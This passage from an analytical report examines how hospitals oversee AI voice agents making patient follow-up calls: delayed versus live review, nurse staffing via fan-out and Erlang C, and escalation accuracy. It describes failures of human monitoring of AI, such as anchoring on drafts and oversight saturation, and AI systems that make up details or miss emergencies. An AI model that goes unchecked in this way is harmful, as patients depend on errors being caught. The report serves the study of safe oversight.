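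This delay was tolerable largely because the conversation took place in a chat app. The GP could hide a bad message and write the correction in the same place, and the patient could expect to hear from the GP before the conversation closed. A phone call can't be corrected this way once it ends. If the example hospital adopted a 15-minute rule for its four-minute calls, nearly every patient would have hung up before the deadline. The hospital would in effect be promising a quick call-back, which is valuable but depends on the patient answering a second call.

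Lizée and colleagues randomised patients, but they compared Mo under supervision with GPs working alone, so the trial cannot show whether patients would have been safer with a five-minute limit or less safe with an hour-long one. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), although only 20% of all patients gave ratings.

### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

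A hospital can allow more time for review if it limits what the software can tell patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice, defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A second model checks every reply before the patient sees it and removes any such advice.

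After the conversation, this guardrailed AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits the note and message if needed, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until a physician has approved it, so the review can happen whenever the physician has time.

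The researchers tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE mostly kept to its limits. A rater found no individual advice in 90% of the conversations and no clear-cut violations in the rest. The physicians accepted AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Their reviews took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician, but the consultation times came from an earlier study.

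A high acceptance rate does not show that the overseeing physicians made good decisions. Independent physicians also assessed the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios (13 of 60) and better in 6.7% (4 of 60). In 43.3% of scenarios, the assessors thought the overseeing physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

This has several possible reasons. AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so the physicians had more room to make them worse. When human clinicians had done the interviews under the same rules, editing improved the diagnosis in 17% to 20% of scenarios. The overseeing physicians also had no special training for the task, and experts can disagree about what a good edit is. The results undermine the common assumption that a human check can only remove errors, although the physicians did consistently correct details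 that AMIE had made up and often added advice to seek more urgent care.

The interviews had gaps that are more worrying for patient calls. Each scenario came with a list of "red flag" questions, which help to confirm or rule out serious conditions. AMIE covered 64.2% of them, and the two groups of human clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a very good clinician would not be expected to ask them all. But a physician listening live can ask a missing question on the spot, while one who reads the transcript later must notice the gap and then reach the patient. When interviewed, the overseeing physicians complained that the system gave them too little flexibility to contact the patient or escalate care.

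### What reviewers miss

Reviewing a conversation later protects patients only if someone does the review. In the Boston study, research staff sent AMIE's transcript and summary to the clinician who was about to see the patient. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had not had a chance to read either document. Staff had to store the transcripts securely and then email them, which took time, and some clinicians found it inefficient to receive them outside their set preparation time.

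In Boston this was not very dangerous, because another physician had already watched the conversation and spoken with the patient. If the clinic had relied only on delayed review, no clinician would have checked those 16 conversations before the appointment.

Clinicians who read the software's output can still miss its errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which had planted factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not correct the errors adequately, and that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one sent at least one reply with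 an error in it, according to Medical Economics. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

This was a simulation with few physicians, who may be more careful with real patients. But they had only 18 messages, and a nurse reviewing calls from a long list would have many more, nearly all of them fine.

One likely cause of the missed errors is anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes an earlier simulation in which clinicians who started from an AI draft wrote replies similar to it, while those who wrote unaided produced significantly different content. The AI's errors usually came from misjudging urgency, and less often from getting medical facts wrong. Judging urgency is the main purpose of a follow-up call. Mass General Brigham reported in 2024 that 7% of AI-generated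 replies would have been unsafe if left unedited.

Review can still be very effective when the mistakes are visible in the text. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. For example, a transcript may read well even if the software never asked the patient about chest pain.

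Review doesn't always save time, either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff made little use of the drafts, nearly always had to edit the ones they did use, and saved time only in some cases. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail can leave physicians with more editing. In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, longer than the example hospital's entire phone call. The 40% saving with guardrailed AMIE may therefore not carry over to short calls. The more dependable advantage of delayed review is that clinicians can do it when they are free instead of when the patient picks up.

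The studies do not establish that live listeners are more alert than reviewers. Nobody planted errors in the Dora or AMIE conversations, so we can't know what share of serious errors the supervisors would have caught. A physician who has watched dozens of uneventful chats may also lose concentration, and the AMIE supervisors described their role as mostly observation.

The ophthalmologists in the Dora trial made their decisions without seeing the software's, which helped protect them against anchoring. This protection doesn't require listening live. A hospital could give a nurse the recording or transcript, ask whether the patient should be discharged or reviewed, and only then reveal the software's recommendation. The nurse would still be limited to the questions the software asked, but would at least have to think about the answers.

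### Which errors can wait?

A hospital can safely delay review only if a clinician can later correct anything the software says, and the software does everything the patient needs immediately during the call.

| Error | Example | When a clinician can still put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | A patient mentions sudden loss of vision and the software moves to the next question | During the call, or by ringing back within minutes |
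| Wrong advice | The software tells a patient to stop taking a medicine | Before the patient follows the advice, perhaps as soon as the call ends |
| Missing question | The software never asks about fever after surgery | Before the patient's condition worsens, if the reviewer notices the gap and can reach the patient |
| Wrong recommendation | The software recommends discharge for a patient who needs an appointment | Before the hospital acts on the recommendation |
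| Wrong detail in the record | The software records the wrong date of surgery | Before another clinician relies on it |

Live supervision has its clearest advantage with missed emergencies and wrong advice. A careful reviewer can handle wrong recommendations and wrong details just as well later, and may do better with the full record and time to read it. If a question was missed, calling the next day is soon enough for a patient who is well, but may not be for one whose infection is getting worse.

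Guardrailed AMIE's approach removes most of the danger from wrong advice, because the software gives patients very little information they could act on. It doesn't help with a missed emergency, and strict limits on advice could make one worse. Vedadi and colleagues count any tailored recommendation as individual advice, which, read literally, would include telling a patient with chest pain to go to hospital. A telephone version would need an explicit exception for emergencies, with wording clinicians had approved in advance, and a way to reach a human immediately.

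The timing of the call also matters. Four weeks after routine cataract surgery, most patients are well and many answers can safely wait until the afternoon. But new flashing lights or a sudden loss of vision may need attention the same day, so Dora's immediate call-back makes sense even then. Two days after a patient with heart failure leaves hospital, many more of the possible answers are urgent, so an overnight review that could be reasonable for the cataract list could be reckless for heart failure patients.

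A live listener will miss some errors and notice others too late. Suppose the software tells a patient that her mammogram was normal when it was not. The call would sound accurate, so a nurse listening to it would have no reason to interrupt unless the correct result was also on the screen. A reviewer with only the transcript would be just as unlikely to notice the error. The hospital can prevent this harm by checking each result against the patient's record before the software dials.

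## How many simultaneous calls can a clinical team cover?

Clinicians can listen to conversations in case one goes wrong, or they can take the calls that the software transfers to them. If every call needs its own listener, 500 simultaneous calls require 500 clinicians, who could make the calls themselves. Taking only the transferred calls requires about seven nurses for the same 500 calls, at the lower of two transfer rates that Hippocratic AI has published.

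Monitoring patients achieves little if nobody is free to respond. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) discusses the death of a 78-year-old woman whose heart rhythm a technician was monitoring from another part of the hospital. The technician saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward, but her nurse was busy with another patient, and the ward put him on hold. He was still on hold when the trace showed that her heart had stopped. He called back, but nobody answered. Sandau and Funk recommend a protocol that names who takes urgent calls, such as a rapid response team, when the patient's nurse is unavailable.

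### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) based this measure on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again.

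Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. A car has a fan-out of about 1, because the driver can hardly look away.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tried to measure neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck. The results were consistently too high because operators stepped in earlier, when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get out of trouble. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long each robot worked between commands. Nurses who are new to a voice agent would probably step in early too, so a hospital shouldn't base its staffing on how long the software could manage alone.

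A nurse who listens to a whole call has no neglect time and a fan-out of 1. If the nurse instead listens to 20 seconds of each four-minute call, the neglect time is 220 seconds, the fan-out is 12, and 42 nurses could cover 500 calls. But they would hear only a twelfth of each conversation, and if a patient mentioned chest pain while no nurse was listening, the software would have to detect it.

Even 42 is too few, because the nurses also need time to move between calls. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. Eventually the operator has no attention left, and another robot adds nothing or makes the results worse.

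Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a machine spends in a queue while the operator deals with another one, and the time it spends in trouble before the operator notices. Cummings and Mitchell measured both in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Queueing delays averaged 35 seconds. Delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all delay in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

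When waiting time was included, the number of drones one person could control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The 36% drop was under management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Of the versions tested, this is the most similar to a nurse leaving calls alone unless something looks wrong. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

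Another group of operators did badly because their software distracted them. It highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, and the operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones in trouble. A grid of calls covered in warning signals could distract nurses in much the same way.

In the dipping-in example, an extra 20 seconds of waiting and catching up per call would cut the number of simultaneous calls each nurse can cover from 12 to 6.5, so the hospital would need 77 nurses instead of 42.

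Software developers who run several AI coding agents at once have run into the same limits. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at a time. The most any had run on their own machine was eight, though one had spread small, isolated tasks across 20 cloud sessions. A developer with five or six agents running described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

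Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention, and tested it with 16 developers. The developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A better dashboard may help a nurse follow more calls without making the nurse better at correcting a call that goes wrong.

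Coding agents are also easier to supervise than patient calls, because an agent that has paused for an answer can wait until its supervisor returns from lunch. But agents still compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. An agent that asks a question it could have answered itself may delay another agent that needs the person's help. On a nurse line, an unnecessary transfer about parking could delay a patient with chest pain.

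### Joining a call midway

A nurse who takes over a call has to find out who the patient is, what the software has asked and what the patient has answered. If the patient and the software together speak about 150 words a minute, the transcript is 300 words long after two minutes. At 238 words a minute, the average silent reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, the nurse needs 76 seconds to read it. The transcript of the full four-minute call takes two and a half minutes to read.

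During that time the patient can wait on hold or keep talking to the software, but if they keep talking, the nurse falls further behind. A summary is quicker to read, but it comes from the same system that has just run into difficulty and may leave out whatever the system misunderstood. The nurse could read the summary and then ask the patient to repeat the main problem, which takes a little longer but checks the summary.

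Sandau and Funk describe a similar gap in heart monitoring. The technician can see the trace but doesn't know how the patient looks, while the nurse at the bedside often can't see the trace, so each needs information from the other to judge an alarm. When planning staffing, a hospital should count the time a nurse spends catching up on a case as part of the transfer, measured from when the nurse picks up the case until the nurse is ready for the next one.

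### How many nurses the transfers need

Mukherjee and colleagues report that immediate transfers fell from 1.22% of connected calls in June 2025 to 0.26% in August. They credit a new version of Polaris, whose specialised models ask more targeted follow-up questions before escalating. The lower rate is an improvement only if the software still transfers the patients who need a nurse.

The example hospital starts 125 conversations a minute. At the August transfer rate of 0.26%, this leads to 0.325 transfers a minute (125 × 0.0026), or about one every three minutes. Assuming each transfer takes a nurse 10 minutes, transfers would occupy an average of 3.25 nurses at any time. At the June rate of 1.22%, there would be 1.525 transfers a minute, which would occupy an average of 15.25 nurses.

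Four nurses could therefore keep up with the August rate on average, but the transfers would not arrive at even intervals. Three patients might need a nurse in the same minute, and then none for the next ten minutes. To answer nearly everyone immediately, the hospital needs nurses who are free much of the time.

The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, gives the chance that a caller has to wait. Let *a* be the load (3.25 here) and *c* the number of nurses. Then:

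Chance of waiting = *Q* / (*Q* + *F*)

*F* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c* − 1)/(*c* − 1)!

*Q* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

Each term in *F* is proportional to the share of time that a particular number of nurses, from 0 to *c* − 1, are busy, so *F* covers every situation in which at least one nurse is free. *Q* covers the situations in which all the nurses are busy, however long the queue. As *a* approaches *c*, the denominator in *Q* approaches zero and *Q* becomes very large, which is why a team with almost no spare capacity keeps so many patients waiting.

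With seven nurses at the August rate, *F* is 24.56 and *Q* is 1.42, so the chance of waiting is 1.42 / (24.56 + 1.42), or 5.5%. The table gives the results for other teams.

| Transfer rate | Nurses | Answered without waiting | Average wait of those who wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (August) | 4 | 38% | 13.3 minutes |
| 0.26% | 5 | 70% | 5.7 minutes |
| 0.26% | 6 | 87% | 3.6 minutes |
| 0.26% | 7 | 94.5% | 2.7 minutes |
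| 0.26% | 8 | 98% | 2.1 minutes |
| 1.22% (June) | 16 | 21% | 13.3 minutes |
| 1.22% | 20 | 82% | 2.1 minutes |
| 1.22% | 22 | 92.7% | 1.5 minutes |
| 1.22% | 23 | 95.5% | 1.3 minutes |

About seven nurses are enough at the August rate, and 22 or 23 at the June rate. To reach a full 95%, a hospital would need eight at the August rate and 23 at the June rate.

The June load is 4.7 times as heavy but needs only about three times as many nurses, because random bunching of calls matters less in a large team. For the same reason, a hospital should avoid dividing its nurses. With one team of eight at the August rate, 2% of transferred patients would wait. If the hospital split the nurses and calls evenly between two clinics that couldn't help each other, 9.5% would wait.

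The next table shows roughly how many simultaneous calls a fixed number of nurses can cover if at least 95% of transferred patients are to reach a nurse without waiting. It again assumes four-minute calls and 10-minute transfers.

| Nurses free to answer | Simultaneous calls at 0.26% | Simultaneous calls at 1.22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 11 |
| 4 | 200 | 43 |
| 8 | 600 | 130 |

A nurse working alone can cover very few calls, because patients avoid waiting only if the nurse is free 95% of the time. Adding a second nurse raises the number of calls they can cover about sixfold.

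These figures depend heavily on Hippocratic AI's transfer rates, which come from a mix of programmes and may not suit a particular patient list. In the Dora trial, about two in five patients got an immediate follow-up call from a clinician. If the example hospital's software referred patients at that rate, 50 a minute would need a nurse. At 10 minutes each, they would occupy 500 nurses, as many as it would take to listen to every call.

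The staffing figures also leave out the escalations that can wait up to 24 hours. These add about 23 cases for the example list at the August rate and about 100 at the June rate. If each case takes 10 minutes, the hospital needs about 4 or 17 more hours of nursing time, respectively.

### What breaks the estimate

Erlang C assumes that transfers arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, that any nurse can take any patient, and that patients hold for as long as necessary. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a pool of human experts in much the same way, but adds a penalty for delay. Each further task in the queue adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. On the telephone, patients also hang up. A nurse then has to call them back, and they may have hung up because they were too unwell to hold.

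The example programme is also too short for the formula to be exact. It lasts 37 minutes and produces about 12 transfers at the August rate, though anything from 6 to 19 would be unremarkable. With seven nurses, fewer than one patient on the whole list would have to wait, on average. Small changes can undo this:

| What changes, with seven nurses scheduled | Patients who wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
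| Transfers take 12 minutes, because nurses need time to catch up | 12% |
| Transfers take 15 minutes | 30% |
| Two of the seven nurses are busy with other work | 30% |
| The transfer rate returns to 1.22% | The queue grows until dialling stops |

The situation in the last row could easily arise in a heatwave. Mukherjee and colleagues mention heatwave safety calls as one of Polaris's uses, and on a very hot afternoon many people on the same list can fall ill for the same reason. If the hospital had scheduled seven nurses and the transfer rate rose to 1.22%, 1.525 patients would arrive each minute, but the nurses could handle only 0.7. When the last call ended, about 25 people would be on hold, and the last of them would wait more than half an hour.

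A fault in the script could be much worse. If an ambiguous question led the software to transfer 5% of patients, there would be more than six transfers a minute, enough to occupy over 62 nurses. No hospital keeps that many nurses in reserve, so somebody would have to stop the dialling.

Managers may create the shortage themselves by giving nurses routine work that they can't drop at once. The seven nurses are busy only 46% of the time, so they can also do paperwork that is easy to interrupt, including the escalations due for review within 24 hours. But if the hospital sends two of them to give injections, only five are left to answer calls. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, 23 nurses at the June rate, who are busy 66% of the time, have little room for other work.

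Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) found evidence of this on hospital wards, where they simulated dangerous heart rhythms and timed the response. Nurses responded more slowly when they felt their workload was heavier, and experience made no difference. The researchers acknowledge they could not fully separate workload from other influences.

A hospital may not notice that its nurses are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents work faster than people can review their work. Reviewers trust the output too readily, or tire of repeated requests and approve them by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Nurses under pressure can also shorten the queue by rushing calls, which would make the average wait look good. The hospital therefore also needs to check how long transferred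 calls last and what happens to those patients afterwards.

A single target of 95% also isn't right for every transfer, because a patient with crushing chest pain can't wait the three minutes that a patient with a question about tablets can. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for AI agents, requires each escalation to have a time limit based on how long the action remains reversible, and describes escalation without a limit as "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight.

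When the human is too slow, a system that follows SARC refuses to act. That works for a doubtful payment but doesn't help a patient with chest pain, who should hear the pre-approved emergency wording immediately instead of waiting for a nurse to become available.

### Slowing the dialler

Ordinary call centres have long matched their dialling to their staff. Their software dials ahead when it predicts that an agent will be free by the time somebody picks up. If the prediction is wrong, the person hears silence or a recording, and regulators limit how often this may happen. In an automated programme, the software starts talking as soon as the patient picks up, so a shortage of staff appears later, when a patient needs a nurse.

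The hospital can reduce the number of transfers by linking the dialler to the nurse queue. For example, the software could halve the number of new calls when only two nurses are free and start none when only one is. This requires no extra staff and doesn't interrupt calls in progress.

If the transfer rate rose to 1.22%, the dialler would have to slow to 27 conversations a minute for the seven nurses to still answer about 94.5% of transferred patients immediately. About 107 calls would then be in progress at a time instead of 500, and the 4,600 conversations would take nearly three hours instead of 37 minutes. The extra time would hardly matter for reminders about next month's appointments.

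The dialler has to slow down early, because calls already in progress can still lead to transfers. With 500 patients on the line, up to six more may need a nurse at the June rate even if dialling stops. If dialling continued until all seven nurses were busy, those six patients would join a queue that moves at 0.7 patients a minute, and the last could be on hold for several minutes.

Slowing down can also harm patients who are still waiting for a call. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can neglect a robot for longer if it moves more slowly, but this doesn't help when the aim is to reach a target quickly. Similarly, during a heatwave, patients at the bottom of a welfare check list might wait until evening for a call they needed at noon. The hospital can reduce this harm by calling the frailest patients first, while the nurses are still free, but it may also need to bring in more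 nurses.

### Clinicians who already cover many patients

Hospitals have some experience of one person watching many patients through cardiac telemetry, in which portable monitors send patients' heart rhythms to a bank of screens, often in another part of the building. One watcher may be responsible for 16 to 72 patients, according to Veeva's trial listing *effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*.

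*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) reports a randomised experiment on how many patients are too many for one person to monitor. The researchers assigned 42 telemetry technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in four-hour laboratory sessions with realistic distractions, such as documenting events and phoning to report them. Most of the heart traces were recordings from real patients. At some point a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment, and the researchers timed how long the participant took to report it.

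Response times rose significantly as the number of patients increased. Watchers with 48 patients missed a 20-second target significantly more often than those in any other group. The 42 watchers were split into five groups of eight or nine, too few to detect a modest difference between 24 patients and 40, so the results don't establish that 40 is safe.

Covering 500 calls would almost certainly take more than 13 nurses, the number needed if each could watch 40 calls at once, as these watchers do with heart traces. A trained watcher can recognise ventricular fibrillation at a glance, but a nurse has to read or hear a sentence, and know something about the patient, to realise that its advice is wrong. Telemetry watchers can also learn their patients' usual rhythms over a shift, while a nurse watching 40 four-minute calls at once would see ten new patients every minute.

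The study does support the more limited conclusion that people became slower as their load grew, even when watching was their only job and they knew researchers were testing them. A hospital that relies on a grid of live calls should expect its staff to slow down too, and should test for this by placing simulated emergencies among the calls.

Anaesthesia provides evidence on clinicians who both supervise and step in, because one anaesthesiologist in the United States often directs care in several operating rooms at once. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) compared 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering on average, and matched patients with similar characteristics.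 They counted deaths within 30 days and six kinds of serious complication.

| Overlapping operations per anaesthesiologist | Patients | Died or had a serious complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Compared with the group with the lightest overlap, the odds of a bad outcome were 4% higher in the middle group (95% confidence interval 1% to 8%) and 15% higher in the group with the heaviest overlap (9% to 21%). Another 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered only their operation.

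The patients were not randomly assigned, and matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. Hospitals that have each anaesthesiologist cover more overlapping operations may also cut back in other ways. But the risk rose with each increase in overlap, as one would expect if divided attention were part of the cause.

Anaesthesia is only loosely comparable to patient calls, because a patient under anaesthetic can deteriorate in seconds, while most people who answer a follow-up call are well. But the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* explains that another anaesthesia clinician stays in the operating room throughout, whereas an automated call has no trained person on the line until the nurse joins.

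The study shows how hard it would be for staff to notice that they were covering too many calls, although it doesn't establish how many a nurse should cover. The difference between 5.06% and 5.75% is about one extra death or serious complication in every 145 operations, which an individual anaesthesiologist could easily attribute to chance. Nurses on a calling programme would find a small rise in harm at least as hard to notice, because they never speak to most of the patients.

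## What is missed when software decides which calls a clinician sees?

A nurse who isn't listening live can step in only after the software escalates a call. The nurse then learns about the patient only from the system they are there to check.

If the software passes on a patient who is fine, the nurse finds out within minutes and has lost a little time. A missed escalation, in which the software fails to pass on a patient who needed help, goes unnoticed during the call. The record shows no concerns, and no clinician will look at that patient or the several thousand others who were not passed on. A hospital can count needless escalations from the nurses' notes, but to find missed ones it has to search the calls that the software did not pass on.

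### How software decides to summon someone

The simplest method is a fixed list of red flags. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a follow-up system that sends any case involving chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) or suicidal thoughts to a clinician, regardless of the language model's assessment. Clinicians can read, debate and test such a list. But it covers only the dangers someone thought to include, and a patient who says they feel "a bit tight across the front" may not trigger a rule about chest pain.

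Rules also depend on the software that supplies their input. In the multilingual version of Dora that Sevgi and colleagues describe, the fixed rules will use a language model's summary of the call. If the summary leaves out a symptom, the rules can't take it into account.

Another method is to have a second model check the first. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Polaris's main model made escalation errors at a rate of 7.4% on its own, compared with 0.07% for the full set of models. A specialised checker can catch something the patient said that the main model missed, but not words the speech recogniser lost before either model received the text. It will also have difficulty detecting that the main model left out a question it should have asked.

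*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,200 scenarios in which a simulated patient wanted something done, such as booking an appointment. The agents often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms, and the share of conversations with acceptable triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. On clinical safety and task accuracy, the best models failed in only 1% to 3% of cases, but these failures included leaving out crisis resources in an emergency.

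A system can also escalate when its confidence is low. Dora-NL1, the Dutch version of Dora, gives its interpretation of each answer a confidence score. If the score is below a set threshold, it asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice, and it treats a symptom it still can't settle as a potential concern. That default is sensible, but repeating the question is riskier. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues tested the system in Maastricht and described the results in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*. Two patients said they had new floaters, which can be a sign of a damaged retina. Dora-NL1 failed to capture the answer and asked again, both patients then said no, and it recorded no floaters. A confidence score is also only the software's estimate of how well it understood the words, so it gives no protection when the software gives a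 wrong interpretation a high score or when a patient is confident but mistaken.

Patients can also ask for a person. Dora flags a call if the patient asks something it can't answer, so worried patients can reach someone even when their symptoms match no rule. But patients have to suspect that something is wrong, know that a human is available and feel able to ask, so someone who puts breathlessness down to age is unlikely to ask.

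### Missed patients and false alarms

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well any of these methods works. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing a clinician whom the software escalates, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it does not escalate. To convert these rates into numbers of patients, a hospital also needs the prevalence, which is the share of patients on the list who need a clinician.

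Assume that 2% of the example hospital's 4,600 connected calls need a clinician. This figure is purely illustrative. It gives 92 patients who need one and 4,508 who don't, so:

Missed escalations = 92 × (1 − sensitivity)

False alarms = 4,508 × (1 − specificity)

The table applies the rates from three studies of Dora to this list.

| Version of Dora | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients caught | Patients missed | False alarms |
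|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora R1, UK | 94% | 86% | 86 | 6 | 631 |
| Dora-CA1, Canada | 96% | 76.6% | 88 | 4 | 1,055 |
| Dora-NL1, Netherlands, week 1 | 100% | 42% | 92 | 0 | 2,615 |

Even with Dora R1's rates, about seven of every eight escalated patients would not need a clinician, because far more people on the list are well than ill. With Dora-NL1's rates, nurses would have to speak to 2,707 patients, which would take 451 hours at 10 minutes each. Speaking to all 4,600 patients for four minutes each would take 307 hours.

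The share of patients who need a clinician matters just as much. If it were 10%, a system with Dora R1's rates would miss about 28 people instead of six. A share that high is more plausible soon after a serious illness than a month after routine eye surgery.

Each study used a different standard, so the three rows can't be used to rank the versions. Meinert and colleagues compared Dora R1 with an ophthalmologist listening to the same call. In Maastricht, Wanten and colleagues compared Dora-NL1's week 1 call with a separate telephone consultation, in which a clinician who hadn't seen Dora-NL1's result asked a set list of questions. They could compare the two calls for 87 of their 105 patients. The clinicians had concerns about just one, and Dora-NL1 flagged that patient along with 50 others. Its 100% sensitivity is therefore based on one patient, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7% to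 100%. Its low specificity is based on 86 patients and is much better established.

Most of the caution was deliberate, because the designers set the thresholds to avoid missing complications. A clinician who later listened to the automated calls without knowing the software's decisions also found potential concerns in about 44 of 100, judging by the published rates. So misheard answers probably explain only a minority of the false alarms. A listener who can't ask follow-up questions has to be careful, whereas a clinician on the phone can take another minute to find out that a patient's red eye isn't new.

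Escalation rules can't detect problems that patients can't feel or don't mention. When the patients came to the clinic for an examination at week 4, four whom Dora-NL1 had cleared needed an unexpected change in care. Three had no symptoms, but an ophthalmic microscope showed inflammation in their eyes and, in one of them, a leftover fragment of lens. The fourth had double vision that came from the other eye. The clinician who listened to the recordings had also missed all four.

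The Canadian study used the harder standard, an examination, from the start. British hospitals use Dora in place of a check four weeks after surgery, according to the conference abstract *Feasibility of an artificial intelligence phone call for post-operative week 1 assessment* (2024), and the researchers wanted to know whether it would work at one week. Hatamnejad and colleagues had Dora-CA1 call patients in Ontario the day before their one-week visit and compared its advice with what optometrists found, including raised eye pressure and inflammation. Its sensitivity of 96% is impressive for a phone call, but of 326 patients, 272 answered and only 161 finished. About half therefore had no result, and a hospital that treated a missing result as a normal one would have cleared them without an assessment.

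For routine use, the best evidence comes from two NHS hospitals. In *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, Higham, Sideri and colleagues followed up 767 patients whom a later version, Dora R2, had recorded as having no concerns. Four of them had an unexpected change in treatment within two weeks, so the all-clear was right for 99.5%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on the example list a system that cleared everyone without asking any questions would be right 98% of the time.

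A more informative measure is the proportion of patients with problems whom Dora R2 flagged. It flagged 446 people, including 75 of the 79 found to need clinical attention (95%). This somewhat overstates its performance, because clinicians phoned the flagged patients, while a problem in a cleared patient counted only if it came to light at a hospital visit within a fortnight. Another 12 cleared patients had a change in treatment after unplanned visits over the following months. Some of these patients' problems probably didn't exist at the time of the call, since the most common one, swelling at the centre of the retina, tends to appear after patients stop their eye drops.

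### One-word answers

Most escalation methods work from a transcript, and patients on these calls say very little. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, looked at more than 2,000 follow-up calls that a voice agent made to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a widely used collection of acted emotional speech.

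The researchers, most of whom work for Dora's maker, Ufonia, wanted to know whether software could tell when a patient was frustrated. They chose 30 calls with signs of dissatisfaction, such as a low rating or a complaint about talking to a machine. Human annotators listened to the patients' turns and labelled 140 of 714 as frustrated. The researchers then gave each turn to five language models, once as text and once as audio.

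Using the transcript text, each model flagged three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, and all five flagged the same three. Having a second model check the first would therefore have helped little, since even running all five would have found almost nothing that one of them had missed. The wording didn't always reveal frustration. Two patients answered "Some of the time" to similar questions, and annotators heard frustration in only one of them, but nothing in the words distinguished the two answers. Adding earlier parts of the conversation barely helped.

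The information was in the sound, but it was hard to get software to use it. On the six calls that three people labelled independently, all three agreed on 75% of one-word turns, nearly the same as for turns of eleven words or more. When told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, but it also raised 77 false alarms among the 278 one-word turns where the patient wasn't frustrated. When given the audio with the same general instruction used for text, it caught four. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught only four even when told to listen for delivery. A hospital that upgrades its model could lose this ability without noticing, so it would have to test again with each upgrade.

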